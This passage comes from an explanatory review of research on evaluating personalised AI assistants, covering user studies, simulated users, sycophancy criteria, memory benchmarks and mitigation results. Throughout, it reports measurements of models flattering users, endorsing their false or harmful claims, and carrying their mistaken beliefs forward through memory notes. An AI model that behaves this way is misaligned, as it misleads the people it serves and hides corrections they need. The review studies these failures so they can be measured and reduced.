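The fine-tuned models scored about 7 points higher than the other two on average, and these four products add up to about 6. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for 1.8 points, roughly a quarter of the gain. These are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way, since a user who enjoys a conversation may write more warmly and get a warmer reply. Still, a developer who looked only at the ratings would have counted the extra flattery as an improvement.

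### What a small model and short answers leave open

All four models in PRISM-X had instructions to answer in about 50 words, as did the models whose answers people rated in 2023. The limit was meant to stop length from influencing the ratings, but it also kept most of the variation in length out of the training data. If Anna wants four lines and Ben wants two pages, a model can hardly learn this from answers that are all one paragraph long. The bias towards longer answers may also exist only at around this length, because people often welcome an extra sentence in a 50-word reply but may not want an extra page in a 1,000-word one.

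The choice of base model matters most for the comparison with prompting. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 has limited ability to work out what a profile implies for a particular question, and Kirk and colleagues did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with leading models and do not claim that their version competes with commercial products. The experiment therefore supports fine-tuning over simple prompts for small open models, but it doesn't show which method a developer should use with a leading model in 2026.

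### Which methods people accept

At the end, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. Active methods, in which the user deliberately supplies the information, averaged 74.2 out of 100. Passive methods, which need no deliberate input, averaged 52.5.

| Method | Type | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Active | 76 |
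| Ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographic details | Passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | Passive | 50 |
| Physical reactions, seen through a camera | Passive | 36 |

Chat history is the most relevant of these to current products. Participants rated it only about 6 points lower than written instructions for usefulness, but 15 points lower for control and 14 lower for comfort. They had just spent almost an hour rating answers, which may have made rating feel more normal than a method they had only read about.

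### Simulated copies of the same people

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using the demographic details, values and preferences the person had written for PRISM. In one version, it read the real participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked those.

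The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ. Four models make six pairs. To calculate τ, they took the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracted the number they put in opposite orders, and divided the result by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. To estimate a ceiling for τ, they compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by the same person's ratings.

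| Source of the ranking | Correlation of overall model scores with the human ones | Average τ with each person's ranking | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A simulator can reproduce a group's totals accurately and still predict individuals poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people in 100 prefer model A and 40 prefer model B. A simulator that picks A for 60 people at random and B for the rest reproduces the totals exactly. But its picks match people's actual preferences only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because they are unrelated to who prefers which model. Errors about individuals cancel in the total when there are equally many in each direction.

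In PRISM-X, the order of presentation affected how simulated participants ranked the models. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best only 7.2%. Real participants slightly preferred the last position. The researchers shuffled the positions, so each model benefited about equally often and the overall ranking did not change. But each simulated person's ranking still depended heavily on the order in which the models happened to appear.

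A developer choosing one model for everybody needs only the totals, but personalisation depends on the individual rankings because its purpose is to find the people whose choices differ from the average. The simulated users contributed little here. Based on the win rates Kirk and colleagues report, giving the average human ranking for every person would produce a τ of about 0.18. That is higher than GPT-4o achieved with its own conversations and not far below what it achieved by reading the real ones.

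The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they rest on only four models, two of which were clearly ahead. When GPT-4o was given the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the per-user one, reversing the most important comparison. But the human ceiling may be too high, because people gave their rankings and ratings only minutes apart and would probably agree less with themselves a week later.

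Simulated users also drifted towards general policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users were more polished, more alike and far more agreeable, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy towards the model, compared with 1.2 for real users. The model tended to become more flattering when a real user did, but slightly less flattering when a simulated user did. A test with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that escalates between the model and real people.

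GPT-4o is an old model by now, and Kirk and colleagues tested only the common method of describing a person in a prompt. Simulators trained on human behaviour may do better. But the choice of simulator can change the result considerably. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one assistant with three language models playing the users. The assistant's average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 with Llama 3.1 70B, 0.92 with GPT-4.1 and 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.

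*Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of customer-service agents, where the user has a specific task to complete. Changing the language model that played the customer shifted the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers made the agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users are useful for finding crashes and comparing very different models cheaply, but they are poor evidence of how well a model fits an individual user.

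### What interviews revealed about a research assistant

A person can also explain what is wrong with an answer, which a score does not show. Balepur and colleagues built MyScholarQA, an assistant that writes reports on scientific literature. It infers a profile from papers the user selects, suggests ways to tailor the report to the question, and writes the report after the user edits the suggestions.

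The first test was offline, with synthetic users and a language model as judge. Given the user's profile, the judge chose personalised suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. But when five researchers tried an early version, they liked the two kinds about equally. The judge had checked whether a suggestion matched the profile, and a suggestion can match it perfectly without being what the person wants for the question at hand.

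Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. The participants brought their own papers and questions and thought aloud as they used the system. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their objections to the rest revealed nine common errors that the offline measures had missed.

| Output | Error | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
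| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the person's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A feature of some papers presented as true of all the person's work | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit of the whole field presented as personal | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" for someone who is Y | 12.2% |
| Suggestion | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Suggestion | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
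| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | The wrong format for this person | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of the requested change missing | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether language models could detect the named errors. They gave four models a definition of each error, six examples and the material the participant had seen, and asked whether the participant had been satisfied. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "satisfied" would be right 67% of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

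This is strong evidence against using an off-the-shelf judge in place of users, though a judge trained on more feedback might improve. Some of the failures may also be due to participants' opinions varying from day to day, but nobody retested them. The 73% shows that people found the system useful, but the interviews included no generic version, so we can't tell how much of that was due to personalisation.

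### When the personalised answer was meant for someone else

Judgements from real people are not enough to test personalisation if the answers were adapted to somebody else. Xuan and colleagues studied proactive assistants, which offer help without being asked. They showed 34 people short illustrated stories about everyday situations, each with a personalised and a non-personalised response. Each person judged ten pairs, and participants chose the personalised response 62% of the time.

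The responses seem to have been personalised to synthetic personas whom the participants knew nothing about. The 62% therefore shows that people found those responses more appropriate in general, perhaps because the training had taught the assistant better timing and more respect for the user's control. It can't show that the responses suited the people who chose them. The margin of error is about 5 points if all 340 choices are treated as independent, and about 7 if each person's choices were modestly correlated (0.1). Xuan and colleagues call the result descriptive.

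The second experiment is closer to a real test. The same people went through ten more situations and gave feedback after each. The assistant adapted to the feedback for some participants, stayed the same for others, and adapted only on odd-numbered turns for the rest. Participants with the adaptive assistant reported the most trust and satisfaction, and those with the alternating one were generally in between. With only about 11 people in each group, these differences are suggestive at best. Participants also responded well to signs that the assistant was using their feedback, even when its new behaviour was not ideal, so their satisfaction may partly reflect feeling heard.

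### A minimum protocol for a human test

These studies suggest a test that most developers of a personalised product could afford:

1. Recruit people who have already supplied their own preferences or chat history, and test them at least a few days later. Going by the margin of error in PRISM-X, about 210 people with four rounds each would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in ratings. A 1.5-point difference would take about 850.
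2. Compare three versions of the same model: one with the person's own profile, one with a stranger's, and a pooled model with no profile. If the product personalises through the prompt, the pooled version should use the same underlying model.
3. Let participants write their own prompts, on at least one familiar kind of task and one new one. Show all the answers to the same prompt side by side, in random order and under labels that change each round.
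4. Fix the main measure in advance. A choice between answers to the same prompt is the simplest, followed by a ranking after a longer conversation. Asking whether an answer feels personalised is no substitute.
5. Give every version the same length limit and check that the answers really are similar in length. Publish the results with and without a control for length, and with and without failed answers.
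6. Retest some of the choices a few days later.
7. Include tasks with a checkable result, and grade the answers for accuracy and sycophancy separately from how much people liked them.
8. Interview ten to twenty participants as they use the system, before the main test, so that there is time to correct what they find.

If the version with the person's own profile does better than the version with a stranger's profile but no better than the pooled model, the developer should keep the pooled model.

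## Telling personalisation from sycophancy

The swapped-profile control can show that people prefer answers that use their own profile to answers that use a stranger's, but it can't separate personalisation from sycophancy. Anna may prefer the mortgage answer that uses her profile because it shows payments she can picture, or because it accepts her mistaken belief that she can leave a fixed-rate deal without paying a charge. Either feature would raise her rating, and either would disappear if the developer swapped in Ben's profile.

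Participants in PRISM-X rated more sycophantic conversations higher. Warning people about flattery may not help much. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which flattery from a computer raised people's evaluations even when they recognised it as insincere. People also can't lower a rating for an omission they don't know about. If the model's answer to Anna leaves out the exit charge, it will look complete to her until she tries to leave the deal.

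### Four criteria

One criterion is whether the user's claim deserves agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, treat sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. It is correct to agree with Anna that a fixed rate protects her from rising rates, but sycophantic to agree that she can leave without paying a fee. This criterion requires a reference answer, and it can miss sycophantic responses that are true but selective. Du and colleagues define sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation, which may be factually accurate. Under their definition, praising only the two good paragraphs of a bad essay would count.

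A second criterion is invariance. The developer asks the same question with different user profiles and checks that the facts and the verdict stay the same, even if the wording changes. This doesn't require knowing the right answer. But the right answer sometimes depends on the user, as when someone with a nut allergy asks whether a recipe is safe for them. The test also doesn't detect sycophancy in a model that flatters everyone equally.

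Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, use a third criterion, whether the model mirrors the user excessively. They accept that, for viewpoints, how much mirroring is excessive is a value judgement. The criterion therefore needs a further rule about what a model may mirror.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, propose the rule that a model may adapt its tone and empathy to the user, but not its beliefs or its willingness to hold a position. They tested nine models with and without a random description of the user, and used a language model to compare the answers. The descriptions made answers more emotionally validating and more hedged, but had no systematic effect on sycophancy on factual questions. They also made the models more open to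 the user's position in debates, and more likely to challenge the user's view of the problem when giving personal advice.

Kelley and Riedl count those challenges as greater independence. But the models made them by drawing on the user's supposed traits, which the researchers had assigned at random. Two people with the same problem could therefore get different diagnoses, which fails the invariance criterion unless the traits bear on the problem.

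The last criterion is whether the user would endorse the adaptation on reflection, knowing what the model had changed or left out. The closest existing test is Kelley and Riedl's GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which someone's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal, such as a person who wants to get fit without injury but prefers extreme workouts. The benchmark can show whether a model serves a stated goal, but GPT-4o wrote both the goals and the preferences, so it can't show what real users would endorse on reflection. To test that, a developer would have to show users the personalised and unpersonalised versions of an answer some weeks later and ask which they wish they had received.

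### Three hard cases

Suppose Anna, whose profile describes her as left-wing, asks whether rent control works. Since the question is contested, the validity criterion would reject an answer that treats either side as settled. But it could miss a slant if the model gives Anna three true points in favour and one against, and gives a conservative user the reverse. The invariance criterion detects this slant if the developer compares the balance of the two answers. The reflection criterion doesn't settle whether the answers are sycophantic, because some people would knowingly choose a one-sided briefing.

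Feedback on a user's own work is harder to check against a reference. If Ben submits a short story and his profile describes a nervous beginner, the model can reasonably start with the strengths and mention only the two faults most worth fixing. An experienced novelist who submitted the same story might get a blunter list of ten. But both should hear about the most serious fault and get the same verdict on whether the story is ready for a magazine. That verdict could legitimately change if the story were for a family newsletter, so the developer should state the purpose in the question and keep it the same for every profile.

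The third case is a user who asks for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. The model has raised concerns, and the user replies that they want help finding a good rate, not an opinion on the plan. The researchers class an answer that drops the concerns and lists lenders as sycophantic, because the user has insisted without offering new evidence. They think the model should help with the loan only after examining the plan. That seems stricter than necessary, because many people would, on reflection, want a clear warning about a risk this large but also expect the model to give weight to an adult's decision. The model could repeat the warning in a sentence and then help.

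Asking for agreement isn't always a problem. If Anna wants a one-sided speech for a debating club, the model is writing in her voice, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues exclude such text from their definition of sycophancy. If she describes a bad day at work and wants sympathy, the model can acknowledge her feelings without judging whether her manager was wrong.

Validity is the better criterion for scoring answers that can be checked, and invariance is better for scoring judgements. Reflection is too slow to apply to every answer, but it can help a developer decide what the model should do when a user's request conflicts with their interests.

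### What a matched profile does

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta built a grader that applies the validity criterion. It first assigns one of seven labels for how well evidence supports the user's claim: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, and unverifiable. The last label covers personal experiences such as an argument with a boss. The grader also rates how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then places the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. If the claim needed correcting and the response didn't challenge it enough, the grader records inappropriate agreement. Contradicting a valid claim counts as a separate error.

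The grader matched the majority view of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 responses. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. Its absolute rates may therefore be somewhat too high, though the differences between conditions should be less affected.

The test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages for 953 synthetic personas. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote each message to get an assistant to endorse a false, harmful or distorted claim, using a detail of the persona that makes disagreement awkward. For example, a persona with real expertise in one field might claim authority in another. The messages vary in subject, pressure tactic, stakes and openness to disagreement.

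Each of 14 models answered the same messages preceded by different material. This material included matched and mismatched profiles, each one paragraph long, and conversations of about 32,000 tokens.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 |
| Matched profile, then a conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
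| Matched profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Conversation containing persona material, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Mismatched profile | Little change |
| Technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

An effect that depends on the right profile would be a success in a test of taste, but here it is harmful because the messages contain claims that the model should resist. The results with the mismatched profile and the technical conversation also show that not just any extra text makes models more agreeable. Conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different persona, so its effect is broader than that of a profile.

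The matched profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The user's manner had a larger effect than the profile did on average. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. High stakes did not reduce the profile's effect, which was about 7 points at both levels of stakes.

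The synthetic personas probably exaggerate the effect because they are more consistent than real people. Claude also wrote every message to exploit the persona's profile, whereas a real user's memory might contain nothing relevant to the claim. But each test stops after one answer, so it can't detect agreement that builds up over a conversation. SycoDrift also leaves out questions of taste and advice with no reference answer, which would have to be tested for invariance instead.

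### Whether preference data and grading rules teach agreement

A model could also learn to agree during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to human choices from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer. Community Alignment uses annotators in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. The table gives the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

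| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Most of the overall gaps are small, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. People also tended to favour agreement when it was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

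The Chatbot Arena column is less reassuring for personalisation. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, as users of a personalised product would, and they preferred agreement most strongly when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. However, the figures are only correlations. The two answers usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

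Developers increasingly replace human judges with a language model that follows written grading rules, or rubrics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness and empathy. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that prioritised it and another that prioritised its opposite, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

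They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning on each rubric. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with rubrics that prioritised the value and 36.93% with their opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. The rubric that prioritised the value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs. Training with a neutral judge resulted in 37.89%, so prioritising the values added only about 2 points. For 20 values chosen at random, prioritising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite in some pairs and less in others. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can train a model to agree inappropriately, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers looked for rubrics that would have this effect.

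### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues used real people's chat histories to test for agreement sycophancy (excessive affirmation or flattery) and perspective sycophancy (excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint). The histories came from 38 American students who took their everyday questions to a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking 90 on average.

The test of agreement used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that history. Changes are in percentage points.

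| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45-point rise for Gemini takes the rate from 30% to about 75%. The regression lets the effect of context vary with gender and politics, so this figure strictly applies only to participants who were neither men nor liberal. Only eight of the 38 were in that group, which makes the estimate less precise than it looks. Jain and colleagues found no significant differences between groups, so the overall average may well be similar.

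The prompt in the memory condition also told the model to personalise the answer, in addition to giving it information about the user. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the user's context. They didn't test the same instruction with a stranger's memory profile, which would have separated the two effects. Unrelated conversations with no personal details raised agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. At least in these models, then, part of the apparent response to the user is a response to any long context. In SycoDrift, by contrast, long technical conversations slightly reduced inappropriate agreement.

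To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the American government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their views. Adding the conversation history made no significant difference on average. But the match was closer when the model could describe the student's politics more accurately. Each additional point on a five-point accuracy scale was associated with a closer match, by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

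Whether this is sycophancy depends on the criterion. The explanation could pass on validity, because a conservative student who reads about a conservative immigration policy may have learned nothing false. It fails on invariance, because the choice of policy changed with the students' politics even though they hadn't asked for one that suited their views.

### How memory preserves a mistake

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) studied how an error from one conversation carries over into the next. Its benchmark, MIST, has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each, language models write a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception to an assistant. The tested model then gets the question along with either the whole conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. Its answer counts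 as sycophantic only if it answered correctly with no context but now gives the wrong answer the user favoured.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |

When Bensal and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the questions again with no context, it switched to the user's answer about 1% of the time by chance. Giving it the whole conversation therefore did no measurable harm on the science questions, while giving it memory notes did a little. The notes did a great deal of harm in the moral dilemmas, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's answer 1.6% of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2% of the time with Mem0's notes.

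The difference arises largely when the memory system extracts its notes. Suppose Ben says that antibiotics will cure his flu, and the assistant explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses. A system that records only what users say about themselves may store "Ben believes antibiotics cure flu" and drop the correction. The next time Ben asks about flu, the model receives his belief without the correction, whereas the full conversation would have included both.

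Bensal and colleagues checked this by changing the text and the surrounding instructions separately. When the model saw the full conversation with minimal instructions, its sycophancy on the moral dilemmas was 12.6%. Replacing the conversation with extracted notes raised this to 27.7%. Keeping the conversation but telling the model to treat it as memories, using the normal instructions for them, raised it to 21.4%.

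Summaries of the whole conversation, however short, led to less sycophancy than the notes did, so brevity doesn't seem to be the cause. The reactions of the simulated assistant and user suggest that the cause is the notes leaving out the assistant's correction. On the moral dilemmas, sycophancy with Mem0 was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when it had criticised it, so the criticism had almost no effect. Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, and Bensal and colleagues think its notes retain more of what the assistant said. When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, because the user's own words now contained the correction.

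A model could take a note that the user puts loyalty before honesty as an instruction to judge moral dilemmas by the user's values. It could not take a note about antibiotics that way, which might explain part of the gap between the results for moral and scientific questions. The answers to the dilemmas would still be unjustified, because the dilemmas came from a dataset that excluded controversial norms.

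### Two benchmarks of memory misuse

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two ways to misuse memory. Cross-domain leakage means bringing a memory from one part of the user's life into an unrelated answer, such as mentioning school experiences in medical advice. Memory-induced sycophancy means bending an answer towards a stored belief when the question calls for a neutral answer. The benchmark has 200 items for each and another 100 where the model ought to use a memory. A language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for misuse, and 3 or more counts as a failure.

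The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. The benchmark's design raises these rates, so they don't measure how often an assistant with memory would fail in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They also counted an item as failed if any of three answers failed. GPT-5.2, the best model, failed 36% of the sycophancy items with one attempt and 59% with three.

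In one control, the researchers swapped in random memories from other items, and sycophancy failures fell to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model. In another, the models had no memories at all, and failures averaged about 30% across five models. That average may be too high, because the judge still saw the stored beliefs and could mistake coincidental agreement for deference. Even so, the original memories clearly caused most of the failures.

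A model can also score well by ignoring what it knows about the user. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the leakage items, but it failed to make full use of a helpful memory 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of a helpful memory only 2% of the time and failed 18% of the leakage items, but it failed 87.5% of the sycophancy items. The ability to use helpful memories seems to be largely separate from the ability to resist misleading ones.

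Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measure a wider problem, which they call over-personalisation, in *OP-Bench*. Of the benchmark's 1,700 items, about a quarter test whether the model brings up irrelevant personal details, half test whether it repeats itself across related questions, and a quarter test sycophancy. The sycophancy items check whether the model accepts a false fact, takes the user's side in a moral dilemma regardless of context, or confirms a memory that doesn't exist. Across six models and four memory systems, adding memory lowered the overall score, where higher is better, by 26.2% to 61.1%.

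That overall drop is a poor measure of sycophancy because it includes repetition, which is a different problem, and because a model without memory scores almost 100 on irrelevant details when it has none to mention. The items with false facts allow a fairer comparison. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false facts was 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with memory, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. Both are older models, and GPT-4o-mini was also the most sensitive to profiles in SycoDrift.

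Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to retrieval. The memory systems returned notes even when none related to the question. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its context, but it is only a rough guide to what determines the answer.

### A two-part test

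A developer can check both validity and invariance in one test of their own product. The test uses 200 questions of taste and 200 of fact, spread over about 100 users. The model answers each question once with the user's own profile, once with a stranger's, and once with none.

Each question of taste has two acceptable answers, such as two holiday plans, and the user has already chosen between them in private. The score is how often the model picks the answer the user chose. For the questions of fact, the developer quizzes users on subjects that have come up in their chats with the assistant and keeps the questions they answered confidently but wrongly. The score is how often the model answers these correctly.

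A test's fact questions should cover only the user's mistaken beliefs, or the test should at least report the results for those separately. Otherwise, gains from true beliefs could hide the losses from false ones. In MIST, when the simulated user was right, Mem0's notes corrected 87% of the moral answers that the model had at first got wrong.

These are invented results for five models, as percentages. Each cell gives the scores with the user's own profile, a stranger's and none.

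| Model | Taste: own / stranger's / none | Fact: own / stranger's / none | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 / 58 / 60 | 92 / 91 / 92 | Personalisation |
| B | 61 / 59 / 60 | 78 / 91 / 92 | Sycophancy |
| C | 74 / 58 / 60 | 78 / 91 / 92 | Both |
| D | 69 / 69 / 60 | 92 / 92 / 92 | Neither: any profile helps |
| E | 54 / 53 / 60 | 84 / 84 / 92 | Neither: any profile distracts |

Model A uses the profile where users differ and ignores it where the answer should be the same for everyone. Model B has learned nothing useful about users' tastes, but it gives up correct answers when it has the user's own profile. Users might like Model C best, because it suits their tastes and agrees with their mistakes. Model D may have improved because the profile shows what a good answer looks like for most people. Model E loses accuracy with any profile, so the extra text is a more likely cause than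 sycophancy towards a particular user.

The wrong answers provide a further check. Model B got 44 of the 200 fact questions wrong with the user's own profile and 18 with a stranger's. If 30 of those 44 answers repeat the user's own mistakes, but only 4 of the 18 do, the model is following the user. If the wrong answers are mostly different from the user's, the profile is causing errors in some other way.

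Two hundred questions are enough to detect a difference of 7 points, about the average effect in SycoDrift. The margin of error on that difference is about 4.5 points, assuming the questions are independent and one version is right and the other wrong on 11% of them, so a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The test would miss a model that agrees with whatever the user has just said, because the user says the same thing in all three versions of a question. The developer should ask the fact questions again with the user's mistaken belief stated in them. In SycoDrift, one model agreed inappropriately with 48% of the messages before it had any user profile.

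Questions about contested politics and requests for feedback on a user's work belong in neither set, because they are more than matters of taste but have no answer key. For these, the developer can submit the same question or story with several user profiles, then have people who can't see the profiles write down each answer's verdict and main reasons. A change of verdict counts against the model unless a relevant fact about the user explains it.

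## Keeping facts, safety and judgment the same for every user

If a test shows that a model suits Anna's tastes but also repeats her mistakes, the developer can change the model's training, what the system saves about her, when it uses that information, or how it writes answers. Any of these changes can also remove personalisation that Anna wants, so the developer has to measure whether the model repeats fewer of her mistakes and whether it still suits her tastes.

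### What to store

The earliest safeguard is to save what users want and leave out their opinions and their assessments of themselves. "Doesn't eat meat" is useful for every meal plan, but "thinks meat causes most cancers" could distort an answer about cancer. The model can infer from "works as a nurse" which terms it needn't explain, whereas "knows more about medicines than most doctors" makes it more likely to defer to the user.

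In PersistBench, models failed more than 90% of sycophancy items on average, whether the memory held a belief, a view of the user's own identity or a claim to expertise. Pulipaka and colleagues advise developers not to store such memories, though they did not test a system that leaves them out. Users would then have to repeat their opinions whenever a request depends on them, such as when they want a wedding speech that reflects their religious views.

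Training a filter for harmful memory notes may be hard. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict when a note would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Most scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Alternatively, the system can store the correction along with the mistake. Bensal and colleagues tested three changes to Mem0, the most consistently sycophantic memory system in their experiments.

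| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas | Accuracy on a recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes also taken from the assistant's replies | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries instead of notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The researchers warned the model that memories might be opinions or misconceptions. This warning was the only change that lowered recall, which they measured with 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten long dialogues. Mem0 mostly records what users say, so to get notes from the assistant's replies, they relabelled them as the user's. Relabelling reduced sycophancy but confused who had said what. Ben's notes might list him as believing both that antibiotics cure flu and that they don't.

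The summaries kept track of who was speaking and were 15% to 25% as long as the conversation. They worked best, but their rate of 12.8% was still about twice the 6.1% with the whole conversation. The system also had no way to update old summaries, so contradictions would accumulate over months of use. Bensal and colleagues think the most promising approach is to take notes that record each view and who held it. Their recall test shows that the system could still find facts about the user, which is only part of useful personalisation.

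### Whether a question needs the profile

Even a carefully chosen profile is irrelevant to most questions. A simple filter gives the model only the memories that are similar enough in meaning to the question. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, and leakage of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero. But failures to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the strict filter had almost the same effect as turning memory off.

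They also had a language model select the memories. This reduced leakage from 50% to 31% and only raised failures with helpful memories from 19% to 27%. It barely affected sycophancy, probably because a user's mistaken belief is often highly relevant to the question. Ben's belief about antibiotics is probably the memory most relevant to a question about flu, so a relevance filter would keep it.

A better gate would check whether the right answer depends on who is asking. The best choice of restaurant depends on the user, and a safe drug dose can depend on whether the user has kidney disease, but antibiotics don't work on viruses no matter who asks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise suggest that a system may need to leave the profile out when a question calls for factual correction.

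Instructions in the prompt can do some of this. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several prompts on five models. Telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed useful personalisation. A prompt written by an automatic optimiser gave a better balance. Its instructions were to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts.

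### How PersonaDual chooses between two ways of reasoning

In *PersonaDual*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose for itself between objective and personalised reasoning modes. The model begins each answer with a marker for the chosen mode.

Training has two stages. In the first, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote examples of objective and personalised reasoning. For the objective examples, it was given only the question. For the personalised ones, it was also given a user profile and had to use details such as the user's job and interests in its reasoning. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 8,000 examples. The fine-tuned model learned to reason in both modes but still tended to favour one.

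The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 9,998 examples to teach the model when to use each mode. For every question and profile, the model has to write the same number of answers in both modes, so that the comparison is fair. Each answer earns a reward r. Its advantage A, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

A = (r − own mode's average) + (own mode's average − other mode's average)

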